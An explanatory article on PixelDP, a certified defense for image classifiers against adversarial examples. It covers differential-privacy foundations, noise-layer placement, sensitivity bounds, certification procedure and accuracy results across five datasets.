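# PixelDP: certified robustness to adversarial examples through differential privacy

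## Adversarial examples, certified defenses and differential privacy

PixelDP is a method for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Mathias Lecuyer, Vaggelis Atlidakis, Roxana Geambasu, Daniel Hsu and Suman Jana, all of Columbia University, introduced it in February 2018 in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. The method adds random noise inside a neural network and averages the network's output over many draws of that noise. It uses the amount of noise to derive a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the prediction. The guarantee's mathematics comes from differential privacy, a theory that computer scientists developed to protect people whose records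 are in a database.

PixelDP produced the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) credit it with that result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, and gave the technique its now-standard name, randomized smoothing.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

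Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a trained network classified correctly and used optimization to find the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. Changes too faint to see made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, label an assortment of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks that the team had trained separately, some of them on different data, so the quirks of a single network could not explain the errors.

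Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise, which bears directly on PixelDP. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. A network can therefore tolerate large random changes fairly well and still fail on tiny, deliberately chosen ones. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" in the input space that random sampling almost never hits. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

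Proofs about small changes require a measure of size, and researchers use several. For example, an attacker might take an image of four pixels with values between 0 and 1, brighten the first pixel by 0.3, darken the second by 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
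| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

(ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually grouped with the others.) Each measure describes a different attacker. A sticker on a stop sign can change a few pixels by any amount, which is a small ℓ0 perturbation. A shift in lighting changes every pixel slightly, which is a small ℓ∞ perturbation.

On images of realistic size, the same ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. Half that size is often enough to change a network's prediction. In the slides of their symposium talk, Lecuyer and colleagues show an image of a giant panda that Google's Inception-v3 network labels a teddy bear after a perturbation of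 ℓ2 size 0.52.

These measures do not capture every attack. Rotating a picture slightly or putting specially made glasses on a face can fool a classifier, but neither change is small in ℓ∞. PixelDP deals only with norm-bounded attacks.

### Defenses in early 2018

Most defenses at the time were what Lecuyer and colleagues call best-effort, meaning that their designers tested them only against the attacks they knew of. Such defenses had a poor record. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed a stronger attack that defeated defensive distillation, an early favorite. Another group argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter in the physical world because even the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but other researchers then built adversarial examples that survive both changes.

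The most damaging evidence came from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), whose *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* appeared in the same month as PixelDP. They examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine relied on accidentally obscuring the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so obscuring it makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. Once Athalye and colleagues had worked around this problem, six of the seven defenses failed completely and the seventh failed in part.

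Two of the broken defenses used randomness, which makes them the most similar to PixelDP. In stochastic activation pruning, the network drops some of its neurons at random on each run. Its designers had tested it only with an attack that takes a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw, and such a gradient points in a nearly random direction. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes, to 0% at an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The other defense resized each ImageNet picture at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers' best attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they had dismissed an attack over the whole range of resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy to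 0.0%.

Other earlier defenses came closer to PixelDP. Liu and colleagues added noise to every layer and took a vote among many noisy copies of the network, and Cao and Gong proposed a similar scheme. Neither group proved any guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues argue that this earlier work offered no way to decide where to add noise, how much is enough, or what one can conclude from adding it. They attribute the failure of the two ICLR defenses to too little noise, set without regard to how strongly the preceding layers amplify a change in the input. Some researchers continued to trust noise on empirical grounds after 2018. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that noise-injecting defenses often still owe their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients, and that the usual five-point checklist for detecting this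 is not conclusive.

One best-effort defense, the adversarial training of Aleksander Madry and colleagues, withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Under attacks of ℓ∞ size 0.031, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and failed attacks, however many, don't prove that none exists.

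Certified defenses try to provide this missing proof. For a given network and input, they compute a certificate, which is a guarantee that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to a stated size, whatever method the attacker uses. Finding the worst perturbation exactly could take hours for one image, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Two groups avoided this by computing a pessimistic bound on the worst case.

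In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently, to bound the effect of an attack on a network with a single hidden layer. On MNIST, they trained a network with 4.2% error on clean images and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 (the ℓ∞ norm) could raise its error above 35%.

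*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) did much better. Its method encloses every output that the network's final layer could produce under attack in a convex region, then checks whether any point in that region would change the label. It handles deeper networks if they use the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. A small convolutional network trained this way for MNIST had 1.8% error on clean images and a proven maximum of 5.8% under attacks of the same size. A conventionally trained network had 1.1% error on clean images and 82% under an actual attack.

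The method was hard to scale. Training that one MNIST classifier took about five hours on a graphics processor and between a hundred and a thousand times the computation of ordinary training. The bound also requires a pass through the network for every input dimension, of which an MNIST digit has 784 and a color image at Inception's resolution has 268,203. Wong and Kolter called the computation "completely infeasible" for domains like ImageNet. In early 2018, then, proofs covered only small networks of particular designs, so anyone with a large network had to choose among defenses without proof.

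### Differential privacy

A hospital that gives exact answers to statistical questions about its patients can reveal one patient's medical status. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how exact answers can do this. Someone could ask how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Each question covers a large group and looks harmless, but the difference between the two answers shows whether X has the trait.

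The remedy is to randomize the answers, so that the contribution of any single person disappears in the randomness. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one row, and for every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(d) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(d') \in S] + \delta .$$

The bound holds in both directions because the two databases are interchangeable. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. If an answer has a 20% probability with one version of X's row, its probability with any other version is at most 22.1%, plus δ. The small δ term allows for outputs where the factor alone would not hold. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually a less accurate answer.

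The inequality holds regardless of what an attacker knows or how much computing power they have, so for privacy, outside information such as a voter register does not weaken the guarantee. This matters just as much for robustness, where one has to assume that the attacker knows the whole network. Large technology corporations and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

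The definition of differential privacy works equally well with any distance between databases, not only the number of rows that differ. The
condition "differ in one row" becomes "lie within distance 1 of each other", and the rest of the definition stays the same. Lecuyer and colleagues take this generalization from 2013 work by Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, which lets them use the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms as the distance.

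PixelDP relies mainly on two consequences of the definition of differential privacy, which Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) count among its inherent properties in *Differential Privacy*.

- **Post-processing.** Any computation on a differentially private output stays equally private, as long as it does not go back to the original data. Someone who holds only the noisy answer can average it, round it or feed it to a neural network without recovering what the noise has hidden.
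- **Group privacy.** The guarantee weakens gradually as the databases move apart. If d and d′ differ in three rows, one can walk from one to the other in three single-row steps and pay the factor e^ε at each, for a total of e^(3ε). (The δ term grows along the way as well.) The same walk works for other distances, so a guarantee for perturbations of size 1 implies a weaker one for perturbations of size 3.

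### The image as a database

Lecuyer and colleagues apply this definition to a single image. The image is the database and its pixels are the rows. The classifier is the randomized algorithm, and it outputs one score for each class. Two neighboring databases are the same image before and after an attacker changes it.

If the scores are differentially private with respect to the pixels, perturbing the image within the chosen distance can barely change their distribution, so the average score of each class can change only by a limited amount. If the top class's average score exceeds the others by a wide enough margin, no such perturbation can change the prediction. The privacy parameters ε and δ determine how wide the margin must be.

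A classifier can hide details of its input and still recognize what the image shows, much as differential privacy lets people learn useful things about a population while learning next to nothing about any individual. Here the pixels are the population, and whether they show a panda is a fact about the population as a whole. A classifier that uses the whole image can therefore recognize the panda even if noise obscures a few pixels or a faint change spread over all of them. Enough noise will hide the panda as well.

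PixelDP uses only the stability that differential privacy requires. It does not try to keep the image secret from the attacker, who already has it.

Differential privacy's post-processing property makes the idea practical for large networks. If PixelDP adds noise near the start of the network, all later layers count as post-processing, so the guarantee holds however deep or complicated they are. Wong and Kolter, by contrast, had to follow a perturbation through every layer, and their bound depended on what each layer did.

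### PixelDP is not private training

In machine learning, "differential privacy" usually refers to training a model so that its parameters reveal little about any one training example. PixelDP uses the same inequality for a different purpose.

| | Differentially private training | PixelDP |
|---|---|---|
| Neighboring inputs | two training sets that differ in one example | two versions of one test image |
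| Private output | the learned parameters | the class scores |
| Where the guarantee needs noise | during training | at prediction |
| Who or what benefits | people in the training data | the prediction on that image |

Training a PixelDP network on patient scans does not protect the patients' privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure is not differentially private, and that a privately trained model need not have PixelDP's stability. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, repeat the point about PixelDP and treat combining privacy with robustness as an open problem, since private models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples and robust models do not protect their training data. Their method adds noise for both purposes and needs a separate privacy analysis for the training data.

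## How the noise layer yields a robustness bound

PixelDP's guarantee combines a short, easy proof about differentially private scores with a way to make an ordinary network's scores private by adding noise. Choosing the amount of noise is harder, because it depends on how strongly the layers before the noise amplify a change in the image.

In the proof, x is an image and x′ is the same image after an attack of size at most 1 in the chosen norm. A_k(x) is the randomized score for class k, between 0 and 1, and E(A_k(x)) is its average over the noise. The classifier predicts the class with the highest average score.

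### Why the average score is stable

Differential privacy bounds probabilities, such as the chance that the panda score exceeds 0.7, but the prediction depends on averages. The proof has to get from one to the other. Lecuyer and colleagues use a standard identity for quantities between 0 and 1:

$$E(A_k(x)) = \int_0^1 \Pr[A_k(x) > t]\, dt .$$

Suppose a score is 0.8 for half of the noise draws and 0.2 for the other half. It exceeds a threshold t with probability 1 when t is below 0.2, and with probability 0.5 when t is between 0.2 and 0.8. If we plot this probability against t, the area under the curve is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is the average score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls this the layer-cake identity, since it adds up the average in horizontal slices.

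Each slice involves a single event, so the privacy inequality applies to it directly. Integrating over all the slices gives

$$E(A_k(x)) \le \int_0^1 \left( e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A_k(x') > t] + \delta \right) dt = e^{\varepsilon} E(A_k(x')) + \delta .$$

This is Lemma 1 of the PixelDP paper, which describes it as "rather obvious but not previously enunciated". The privacy guarantee holds in both directions, so x and x′ can be swapped. An attack can therefore raise an average score s to at most e^ε·s + δ and lower it to no less than (s − δ)/e^ε. For outputs between 0 and b, bδ replaces δ in both bounds.

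The lemma fails for outputs that can be negative. An output that always equals −1 is perfectly private, yet with ε = 1 and δ = 0 the inequality would require −1 ≤ −2.72. An earlier version of the paper wrongly applied the lemma to such outputs, and Lecuyer and colleagues later corrected this by bounding the positive and negative parts separately. The correction matters for regression, where a network predicts a number. Classification scores lie between 0 and 1, so the mistake did not affect the paper's results for classifiers.

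### From stable scores to a stable prediction

Let k be the top class and i any other class. The prediction survives the attack if the lowest value that the top score can reach is still above the highest value that the other score can reach:

$$\frac{E(A_k(x)) - \delta}{e^{\varepsilon}} \;>\; e^{\varepsilon} E(A_i(x)) + \delta .$$

Multiplying by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the condition in Proposition 1:

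$$E(A_k(x)) \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \ne k} E(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

The factor e^(2ε) appears because the attack may divide the top score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up score by e^ε at the same time. The additive term is δ + e^ε·δ. The first δ is what the top score can lose before it is divided. The second is what the runner-up can gain, and it becomes e^ε·δ when both sides of the inequality are multiplied by e^ε to clear the division.

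Lecuyer and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for their main experiments. With these values, e^(2ε) is about 7.39 and the additive term is about 0.19. Two predictions with the same top score can then fare differently:

| Average scores, top and runner-up | 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible top score under attack | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Highest possible runner-up under attack | 0.19 | 0.32 |
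| Top score that Proposition 1 requires | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Robust according to Proposition 1? | yes | no proof |

If the result is "no proof", the network may still be robust at that image, but the privacy guarantee alone is too weak to establish it.

The test is demanding. Because the scores sum to 1, a top score above about 0.903 always passes, but whether a lower one passes depends on how the rest of the total is divided among the other classes. A smaller ε makes the test much easier to pass. At ε = 0.1, a runner-up score of 0.10 requires a top score of only 0.23. But this ε requires ten times as much noise, and a network under that much noise may no longer give any class a high score.

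### Why δ is not a chance of failure

The certificate concerns an average, and Proposition 1 already deducts the worst-case effect of δ on that average. A certificate with δ = 0.05 is therefore not wrong one time in twenty, even though people who work on privacy often describe δ as the probability that the e^ε guarantee fails.

Suppose an attacker could change a score arbitrarily on 5% of the noise draws. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, its average would change by at most 0.05. Lemma 1 includes this amount as δ, and the term (1 + e^ε)δ in Proposition 1 accounts for it. A larger δ makes the test in Proposition 1 harder to pass, but a prediction that passes is still robust with certainty.

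This certainty applies to the exact average scores. A real network is too complicated for anyone to calculate these averages, so PixelDP estimates them from repeated runs. This sampling is the only source of uncertainty in its certificates.

### How much noise to add

To make the scores private, PixelDP splits the network in two. The function g computes the layers before the noise and h computes the layers after it, so the original network is h(g(x)). The PixelDP network is

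$$A(x) = h(g(x) + Z),$$

where Z is a fresh random draw for every run, with an independent value for each coordinate of g's output. If g(x) + Z is private, so is everything that h computes from it, by post-processing.

A change in the image reaches the noise layer only after passing through g, which may amplify it. The sensitivity of g is the largest possible amplification:

$$\Delta_{p,q} = \max_{x \ne x'} \frac{\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert_q}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_p} .$$

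The subscript p stands for the norm that limits the attacker, and q for the norm that the noise distribution requires. For an attack of size L, Lecuyer and colleagues offer two choices of noise:

- **Laplace noise** with standard deviation √2·Δ_{p,1}·L/ε, which gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy.
- **Gaussian noise** with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ))·Δ_{p,2}·L/ε, which gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε ≤ 1.

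The Laplace formula follows from the shape of the distribution. The density of Laplace noise falls off as e^(−|z|/b), where b is its scale. If an attack shifts the center of the noise, the density at any given output changes by a factor of at most e^(s/b), where s is the ℓ1 size of the shift. An attack of size L shifts g's output by at most Δ_{p,1}·L. Setting b = Δ_{p,1}·L/ε therefore limits the factor to exactly e^ε, and a Laplace distribution of scale b has standard deviation √2·b. (The paper's recipe for computing certificates omits the √2. That is correct if its σ means the scale b, but if σ means the standard deviation, the recipe overstates the certified size by 41%.)

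The Gaussian density falls off much faster in the tails, as e^(−z²/2σ²), so the ratio between two shifted Gaussians grows without limit far from their centers. No finite ε bounds this ratio for every output, so δ has to account for the rare outputs where the ratio exceeds the bound. But the Gaussian formula depends on the ℓ2 size of the shift, which can be far smaller than its ℓ1 size when the shift spreads over many coordinates.

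With L = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and sensitivity 1, the Gaussian formula gives a noise standard deviation of σ = 2.54 × 0.1 ≈ 0.25, which is more than the guarantee needs. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is about 65 of the 255 brightness levels, and the noise is added independently to each value. An attack of ℓ2 size 0.1 could change a single pixel by 25 levels. Over a whole image at Inception's resolution, the noise has an ℓ2 size of about 131, some 1,300 times that of the attack. The defense is possible only because networks tolerate random changes much better than changes chosen by an attacker.

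Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the additive term in Proposition 1 from 0.19 to 0.04 but requires 22% more noise under the Gaussian formula.

L is the construction attack bound, the attack size for which the designer sets the noise. By group privacy, the same noise also gives guarantees for attacks of other sizes, with ε proportional to L in both formulas. Lecuyer and colleagues write that attacks twice as big "halve" ε, but ε doubles, as in the formula they print beside this claim. Phan and colleagues state the relation correctly.

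The same scaling means that a prediction that failed the test can pass it for smaller attacks. Against attacks of size 0.05, the network in the example has ε = 0.5, and the scores 0.90 and 0.10 pass because Proposition 1 then requires a top score of only 0.40. Attacks of size 0.2 would raise ε to 2. The Laplace guarantee still holds at that value, but it requires the top score to be about 55 times the runner-up. The Gaussian formula is proven only up to ε = 1.

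The original design has no Laplace option for ℓ2 attacks. A shift of ℓ2 size 1 spread evenly over d coordinates has an ℓ1 size of √d, so converting an ℓ1 guarantee directly to ℓ2 multiplies the required noise by √d. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, put this factor at about 111 for the noise layer of their network. They avoid it by adapting a known result that allows a small δ. With independent noise on each coordinate, the log of the density ratio is a sum of many independent terms that partly cancel, and the remaining fluctuation depends on the shift's ℓ2 size, not on d. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this Laplace defense against ℓ2 attacks requires a standard deviation of 3.73L, compared with 2.54L for Gaussian noise.

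### Where to put the noise

Lecuyer and colleagues describe four possible positions for the noise layer, which differ mainly in how hard it is to find the sensitivity of g.

When the noise layer comes directly after the input image, g is the identity function, so its sensitivity is 1 for ℓ1 attacks with Laplace noise and for ℓ2 attacks with Gaussian noise. Standard randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise at this position.

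**After the first layer.** The first layer of an image network is usually linear, which means that it multiplies the image by a matrix W of learned weights. Its sensitivity is then a norm of W. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Attack | Noise | Sensitivity of the layer | Value for W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Laplace | largest column sum of absolute values | 7 |
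| ℓ1 | Gaussian | largest Euclidean length of a column | 5 |
| ℓ2 | Gaussian | largest singular value (the most W can stretch a vector) | 6.7 |

For ℓ∞ attacks, the exact norm is hard to compute, so Lecuyer and colleagues use crude bounds. One of these multiplies the largest singular value by the square root of the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, that means adding 55 times as much noise. They acknowledge that their results for ℓ∞ attacks are worse as a result.

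Halving all the weights in W halves the sensitivity and the noise, but it also halves the signal, so the network gains nothing. Accuracy depends on how much useful signal the layer passes on for a given sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues hold the sensitivity constant during training, since the network could otherwise make the noise negligible by scaling up its first layer. In their CIFAR and house-number networks, they also removed a step that standardizes each image before the first layer, because it makes the sensitivity depend on the image. Removing it slightly raised accuracy without the defense.

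Overestimating the sensitivity keeps the certificate valid but can greatly reduce accuracy. For ℓ1 attacks on a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image, PixelDP adds up all the weights that apply to one color channel. This is exact if the grid moves one pixel at a time, because each pixel is then multiplied by every weight. Yan and colleagues applied the rule to a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into separate patches and multiplies each by the same weights. Each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch, so the rule greatly overestimates the sensitivity. Holding the overestimate at 1 required weights so small that the signal was about 4% of the noise, even at L = 0.03. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.87%, compared with 92.92% for the network without noise. With the exact sensitivity and the same amount of noise, it was 70.83%.

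When the noise layer is deeper in the network, the combined sensitivity of the layers before it is at most the product of their separate sensitivities. ReLU has sensitivity 1, so it leaves the product unchanged, but the bound gets looser with every layer that can amplify its input. For example, if one layer doubles one coordinate and halves another, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. Their true combined sensitivity is 1, but the product is 4. With ten layers alternating in this way, the true sensitivity is still 1 but the product is 1,024, so the bound requires 1,024 times as much noise as the true sensitivity would.

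Some layers have no usable bound on their sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues mention batch normalization, a common layer that rescales its inputs using statistics of the data. A transformer's attention layers, which let every patch influence every other, can amplify a change without limit unless their inputs are restricted. Yan and colleagues tried adding noise after the first attention block of a network for reading house numbers. Accuracy stayed at the level of the noise-free network however much noise they added, because the network had learned during training to cancel the effect of the noise. It still had no certificate, because there was no bound on the sensitivity.

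Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound, and treating the rest of the network as post-processing. In their experiments, they always added it directly after a first convolution.

The noise layer can go in a separate autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, often to remove noise from it. The designer trains a small autoencoder with the noise layer inside and places it in front of an existing classifier. The classifier receives only the autoencoder's private output, so its scores are private too. The classifier needs some further training to adapt to the slightly degraded images, but its structure does not change.

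To apply PixelDP to ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose encoder had three convolutional layers, with the noise added after the first. They then froze the autoencoder, attached a pretrained Inception-v3 network, and trained the combination for 20,000 more steps. Others had already trained Inception, which took the most computation, and the autoencoder was far smaller and faster to train.

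The design also allows the classifier to be replaced without a new analysis of its layers. Yan and colleagues repeated the ImageNet setup with Gaussian noise and two different classifiers, Inception-v3 and a Vision Transformer that is about three percentage points more accurate without noise. At L = 0.1, the noise reduced accuracy by 4.1 points for Inception-v3 and 4.2 for the Vision Transformer. At L = 1, the reductions were 27.0 and 29.3 points. The Vision Transformer remained more accurate in both cases.

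### No path around the noise

Post-processing extends the privacy guarantee to the later layers only if they use the noisy values alone. Many networks have skip connections, which carry one layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in later. If a skip connection starts before the noise and ends after it, the later layers also receive g(x) without noise, and neither the privacy guarantee nor the certificate holds. Skip connections that start after the noise don't affect the guarantee, so PixelDP works with residual networks, which rely on skip connections.

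Later work relaxed this rule. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a network can use the original image any number of times, provided that it adds fresh Gaussian noise each time and the privacy loss from every use is counted. Two uses with noise of standard deviation 0.5 incur the same privacy loss as one use with noise of 0.35. The second use can depend on the result of the first without adding to the loss, and the team used this to have a network locate the relevant part of an image before examining it more closely. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the idea to a front end that, like PixelDP's autoencoder, reconstructs the image before classification. The front end starts from pure noise and steers an image generator toward the original image over many steps, adding up the privacy loss from each.

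## Training, certifying a prediction, and the measured results

PixelDP's proof requires noise only at prediction time, so it would also hold for a network trained without noise, but such a network would make few correct predictions to certify. When Lecuyer and colleagues added even tiny amounts of noise to a CIFAR-10 network trained without it, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Cohen and colleagues explain that in thousands of dimensions, an image plus Gaussian noise almost never lands near a natural image, so a network trained only on clean images doesn't learn to classify noisy ones.

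### Training with the noise in place

PixelDP keeps the noise layer active during training. The layer draws new noise once each time an example passes through the network. Each image passes through many times, so the network trains on many noisy versions of it. The loss function and optimizer are the same as for the original network.

For guarantees against ℓ1 attacks, PixelDP holds the first layer's sensitivity fixed during training by dividing each column of the layer's weight matrix by that column's size. In the toy matrix W above, both columns have Euclidean length 5. Dividing them by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), so the sensitivity for Gaussian noise becomes 1.

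Rescaling W is not enough for ℓ2 attacks, because its largest singular value would still be 1.34. After each training step, Lecuyer and colleagues instead apply a projection that pushes all the layer's singular values toward 1. The projection comes from Parseval networks, an earlier design by Cissé and colleagues. The layers after the noise train as usual.

### From noisy runs to a certificate

To certify a prediction, PixelDP runs the network on the same image many times with fresh noise and averages the scores of each class. These averages are only estimates, so it computes a lower bound for the top class and upper bounds for the others that all hold together with a chosen confidence η, for example 95%. Proposition 2 repeats the test of Proposition 1 with these bounds in place of the exact averages:

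$$\hat{E}^{lb}(A_k(x)) \;>\; e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \ne k} \hat{E}^{ub}(A_i(x)) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

ε grows with the size of the attack, so PixelDP searches for the largest size at which the prediction still passes and reports that size as the certified radius.

The width of the bounds depends on the type of score. For a network's usual scores, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the average. Each run can instead be recorded as a vote, with 1 for its top class and 0 for the rest. Because votes are counts, they permit the tighter Clopper-Pearson interval. For example, suppose a ten-class network is run 300 times and the average scores are 0.90 for the top class and 0.10 for the runner-up. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the top score above 0.80 and the runner-up below 0.20. If the scores are votes, the Clopper-Pearson bounds are 0.84 and 0.16.

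Sampling error noticeably reduces the certified radius. For a network built for L = 0.1 with δ = 0.05, exact averages of 0.90 and 0.10 would give a radius of 0.098. With Clopper-Pearson bounds from 300 votes, the radius is 0.074; with 3,000 votes, it would be about 0.09.

Voting also pushes the average scores further apart, because the top class in a run gets a full vote even if it leads only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues found that voting gave higher certified accuracy but slightly lower accuracy under actual attacks.

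With η at 95%, the bounds for a given image fail to contain the true averages at most 5% of the time. If they fail, the certificate may be wrong, though the prediction may still be robust. The 5% is the chance of unlucky noise draws during certification, not the share of attacks that succeed, and an attacker can't increase it by trying more perturbations. More draws allow higher confidence for the same radius.

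A deployed classifier also has to estimate its averages on the attacked image, where the certificate guarantees only that the right class stays ahead, possibly by a tiny margin. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can bring the top two classes almost level without leaving the certified radius. A classifier that abstains when a vote is too close will then abstain often, and one that always answers may pick the wrong class by chance. Requiring a minimum lead for certification would prevent this but make the certified radius smaller.

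PixelDP can average many noisy runs because its noise is not there to keep data secret. In a privacy application, this averaging would be a serious mistake, because each answer about a patient reveals a little more, and the average of 300 answers has about 17 times less noise than a single one. In PixelDP, the privacy inequality describes the distribution of a single noisy run, and Lemma 1 uses it to limit how far an attack can move that distribution's mean. Repeated runs measure this mean more precisely without changing it.

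### Accuracy on five datasets

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small color images in 100 classes) and SVHN (house-number digits from Google Street View). They used Inception-v3 behind the noisy autoencoder for ImageNet, a 28-layer residual network for the two CIFAR datasets and SVHN, and a small convolutional network for MNIST. The table shows accuracy without any attack, for networks with ℓ2 guarantees at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

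| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| L = 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| L = 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| L = 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| L = 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

As L increases, accuracy drops sooner on harder datasets. On MNIST it barely drops up to L = 0.3, but at L = 1.0 the network is no more accurate than one that always answers with the same digit.

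Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, it is 59% at a radius of 0.09 for the network with L = 0.1, and 40% at 0.2 for the network with L = 0.3. The slides of Lecuyer and colleagues give more values for what appear, from their accuracy, to be the same two networks:

| ImageNet network | Accuracy | Certified at 0.05 | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.2 |
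|---|---|---|---|---|
| less noise | 68% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| more noise | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

The fall to zero is sudden because the Gaussian formula holds only for ε ≤ 1. With δ = 0.05, a network built for attacks of size L reaches ε = 1 at exactly that size, so the formula cannot certify robustness to larger attacks, however confident the network is. A larger δ raises the limit, but only to about 1.45 times L, even when the scores are a perfect 1 and 0.

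The best noise level therefore depends on the size of the attack one wants to withstand. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is highest for the L = 0.03 network up to a radius of 0.03, for the L = 0.1 network from there to a little above 0.1, and for the L = 0.3 network beyond that.

Accuracy also depends on where the noise is added and whether it is Laplace or Gaussian. In an early draft of the paper, Lecuyer and colleagues compared adding noise after the first layer with adding it directly to the image, using CIFAR-10 at L = 0.3. Noise on the image lowered ordinary accuracy from 75.9% to 69.3% but raised certified accuracy at radius 0.3 by ten points. For ℓ1 attacks at L = 0.1, certified accuracy at radius 0.19 was 73% with Laplace noise and 65.4% with Gaussian noise. At L = 0.3, Gaussian noise did better by 1.5 points.

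### Accuracy under attack

A certificate gives only a minimum robustness, and a network may withstand much larger attacks in practice. To measure how much larger, Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images per dataset with a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that averages the gradient over several noise draws.

The PixelDP paper compares PixelDP on CIFAR-10 with the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same, 87.0% for PixelDP and 87.3% for Madry's network, and PixelDP did as well or slightly better under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 comparison favors PixelDP because Madry's network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than Madry's network. At size 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to 0%, while Madry's network had 22%.

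Lecuyer and colleagues also considered an application that acts only on certified predictions and leaves the rest to a person. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of these were correct. Under ℓ2 attacks up to size 1.1, the certified predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than those of Madry's network, which had to classify every image.

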